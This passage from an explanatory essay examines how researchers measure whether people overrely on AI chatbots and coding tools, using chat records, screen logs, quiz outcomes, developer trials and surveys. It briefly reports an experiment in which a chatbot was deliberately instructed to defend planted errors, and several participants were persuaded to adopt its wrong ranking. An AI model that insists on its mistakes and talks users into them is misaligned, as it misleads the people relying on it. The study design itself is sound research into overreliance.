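Expressions of uncertainty made little difference in these records. After an answer that contained one, users were about 10% more likely to check the answer, relative to accepting it, and about 4% more likely to challenge it. Hedging had clearer effects in some of the experiments, but there the researchers chose which answers to hedge. In real conversations, models may hedge more on some kinds of question than on others, and the chat records don't show when a user reacts to a hedge by searching the web in another tab.

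Real answers also gave users little to check. About 32% mentioned research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% included a written-out web address. In the Theta experiment, by contrast, people who got sources always had three working links. The record had no source for 39.8% of the Perplexity answers that seemed to cite something, so some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved.

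Even a correct label doesn't show whether the user acted on the answer. Suppose Hana asks which form she needs to renew her passport, and the chatbot names one. If she replies, "And how much does it cost?", Biswas and Lin's method counts her as accepting the answer. She may have confirmed it on the government's website, or she may be about to send the wrong form. If she asks, "Are you sure?" and sends the form when the chatbot says yes, the method counts her as checking, even though she relied on the chatbot.

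Biswas and Lin also had to leave out any answer that the user did not reply to, including the last answer in a conversation if the user left without responding. Some people leave because they have what they need and others because they have given up, so the omitted answers may include both the ones people relied on most and the ones that led them to give up.

### What users do on the screen

In their experiment with planted errors, Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of overreliance in participants' on-screen actions. Participants had 15 minutes for each task. The researchers cut the logs into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used a program to group similar stretches. The program produced 154 groups, of which 54 passed tests of consistency. In 18 of those 54, overreliance was clearly high or low.

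When planning a trip to Copenhagen, people who overrelied on the chatbot tended to copy and paste five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who overrelied less did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. They also tended to read the instructions carefully before starting. In a quiz on ranking survival equipment, people who overrelied went back to the chatbot for each item, while the others read its answer once and did the ranking themselves.

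Nine participants in the quiz hesitated and questioned the chatbot's ranking, then adopted it. One wrote that the chatbot "convinced me" after they had discussed their disagreement. The chat alone would mislead a reader about how much these participants relied on the chatbot. Biswas and Lin's method would count many of their messages as checking or challenging, although the participants ended up overrelying.

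The link between pasting and overreliance follows partly from how overreliance was measured. Anyone who pastes a paragraph containing a planted error will get a high overreliance score unless they remove the error. The chatbot also had instructions to stand by its mistakes, so questioning it may have been less useful than questioning an ordinary model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone may paste a lot because they are short of time rather than because they trust the chatbot.

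The researchers also say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance, so these signs have no accuracy figure. A company that warned every user who pasted often would not know how many of them had read the text carefully first.

### From advice to a submitted answer

Chat records show more about reliance when researchers link each conversation to what the person did afterwards. Zheng, Hao and colleagues, in *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), did this with quizzes in university mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health courses. In autumn 2023, they replaced students' usual peer tutors with GPT-4 for 30 minutes of a session. They then compared 315 conversations with the quiz answers 182 students submitted.

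Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether ChatGPT's advice was right, whether it was relevant, and whether the student followed it. Teaching assistants marked the final answers. Adding up the published categories gives these totals:

| ChatGPT's advice | Conversations | Student followed it | Right answers among those who followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 (50%) |
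| Right but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 (57%) |

Students followed the advice in about 52% of all conversations. They followed wrong advice slightly less often than advice that was right and relevant, so they were only a little better than chance at telling the two apart.

Oddly, the last column shows that students who followed wrong advice got the question right at least as often as those who followed right advice. With only 30 such cases, chance may explain some of this, but the labels may also be unreliable. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human judges more than 85% of the time, but the researchers had only 30 hand-labelled cases and used some of those as examples for the model.

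"Following" advice can also mean different things when the advice covers only part of a solution. One student asked ChatGPT for the formula that relates heat to entropy, got the correct one, and then put the wrong temperature into it. Zheng and colleagues classify this as following correct advice but failing to apply it, yet their explanation of the example says that the student did not follow the advice. A researcher who can see the final answer may therefore still find it hard to tell whether someone relied on a chatbot.

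The students were new to ChatGPT in 2023, so their rates of reliance are out of date. The method is still useful because it doesn't require people to give their own answer first.

### Coding tools and continued use

Developers who keep choosing an AI tool reveal something about their willingness to work with it that a rating can't. Trials of coding tools can also measure whether the tool helps them. Libnanews describes a 2025 result from three company trials with 4,867 developers, in which a random group got access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Those who used it completed about 26% more tasks a week, although the individual trials gave imprecise results and a count of tasks doesn't measure the quality of the software.

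METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got the opposite result in a narrower setting. Between February and June 2025, it studied 16 experienced developers doing 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had known for five years on average. They may have had less to gain from help than someone new to the code. The result is dated because AI tools have improved greatly since then.

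Developers can't tell from their own impressions which result applies to them. In the JetBrains survey, 76% of regular AI users said AI made coding and development faster, but 58% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI's output. A developer may notice how quickly the code appears and forget the time she spent checking it. A developer who saves no time may still want to keep the tool because it reduces mental effort, as 48% of regular users said it did.

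The benefit of AI is harder to measure when people don't want to work without it. Suppose Priya has ten tasks that would each take her four hours without AI. AI would halve the time for five tedious ones and make no difference to the other five, reducing her total from 40 hours to 30. A trial asks her to submit tasks and forbids AI on a random half of them. If she withholds the five tedious tasks because she dreads doing them without AI, the trial will find no benefit, even though AI would save her a quarter of her time across all ten.

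Her refusal is also evidence about willingness to work again, and it is stronger evidence than a questionnaire answer because she gives up the chance to take part with those tasks. But it shows only that she prefers AI for tedious work. She might happily do the other five tasks without it.

A developer can often run suggested code to see whether it works, while someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Palau has no such immediate test. The developer can also keep half a suggestion and rewrite the rest. Continued use is therefore better evidence of how well a coding tool performs than of how well a chatbot answers factual questions.

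### Why people come back

It is easy to count how often people return to a model, but hard to tell why they do or don't. In the university quizzes, 87 of the 182 students used ChatGPT for only one question, although students saw three questions on average. Zheng and colleagues suggest that some had a bad first experience, some missed their human tutors, and some already knew the other answers.

The published figures give only weak support to the idea of a bad first experience. The students who used ChatGPT once got that question right 33% of the time, compared with 46% across all the conversations of students who used it more than once. Weaker students may have been more likely to give up after one attempt, or the 30 minutes may have run out. A better comparison would use only each student's first conversation.

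People may return to a chatbot out of habit. Someone who has one open all day may type a question into it without considering a search engine. Price can also keep people returning, because someone who has paid for a month of one chatbot can ask it another question at no extra cost but would have to pay again to try a rival.

People who use AI at work may not have chosen to. Libnanews reports that Uber assigns more than 70% of its requests for code changes to AI agents, by the company's own count, so an engineer there who uses one every day may be following the company's process. Pressure can also come from outside the company. Marc Backes, a software engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout*, says that his manager doesn't push him to use AI and that AI has made coding less fulfilling. He uses it anyway because "If I don't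 keep up, I will be left behind."

Asking people whether they want to keep using a model can separate some of these reasons from preference. In the 2026 developer survey, similar shares of respondents used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but slightly more wanted to keep using Anthropic's, a difference that a count of users would not have shown. The answer still depends on what people imagine using instead, and the student stuck at 2 a.m. would probably say yes to any chatbot available at that hour.
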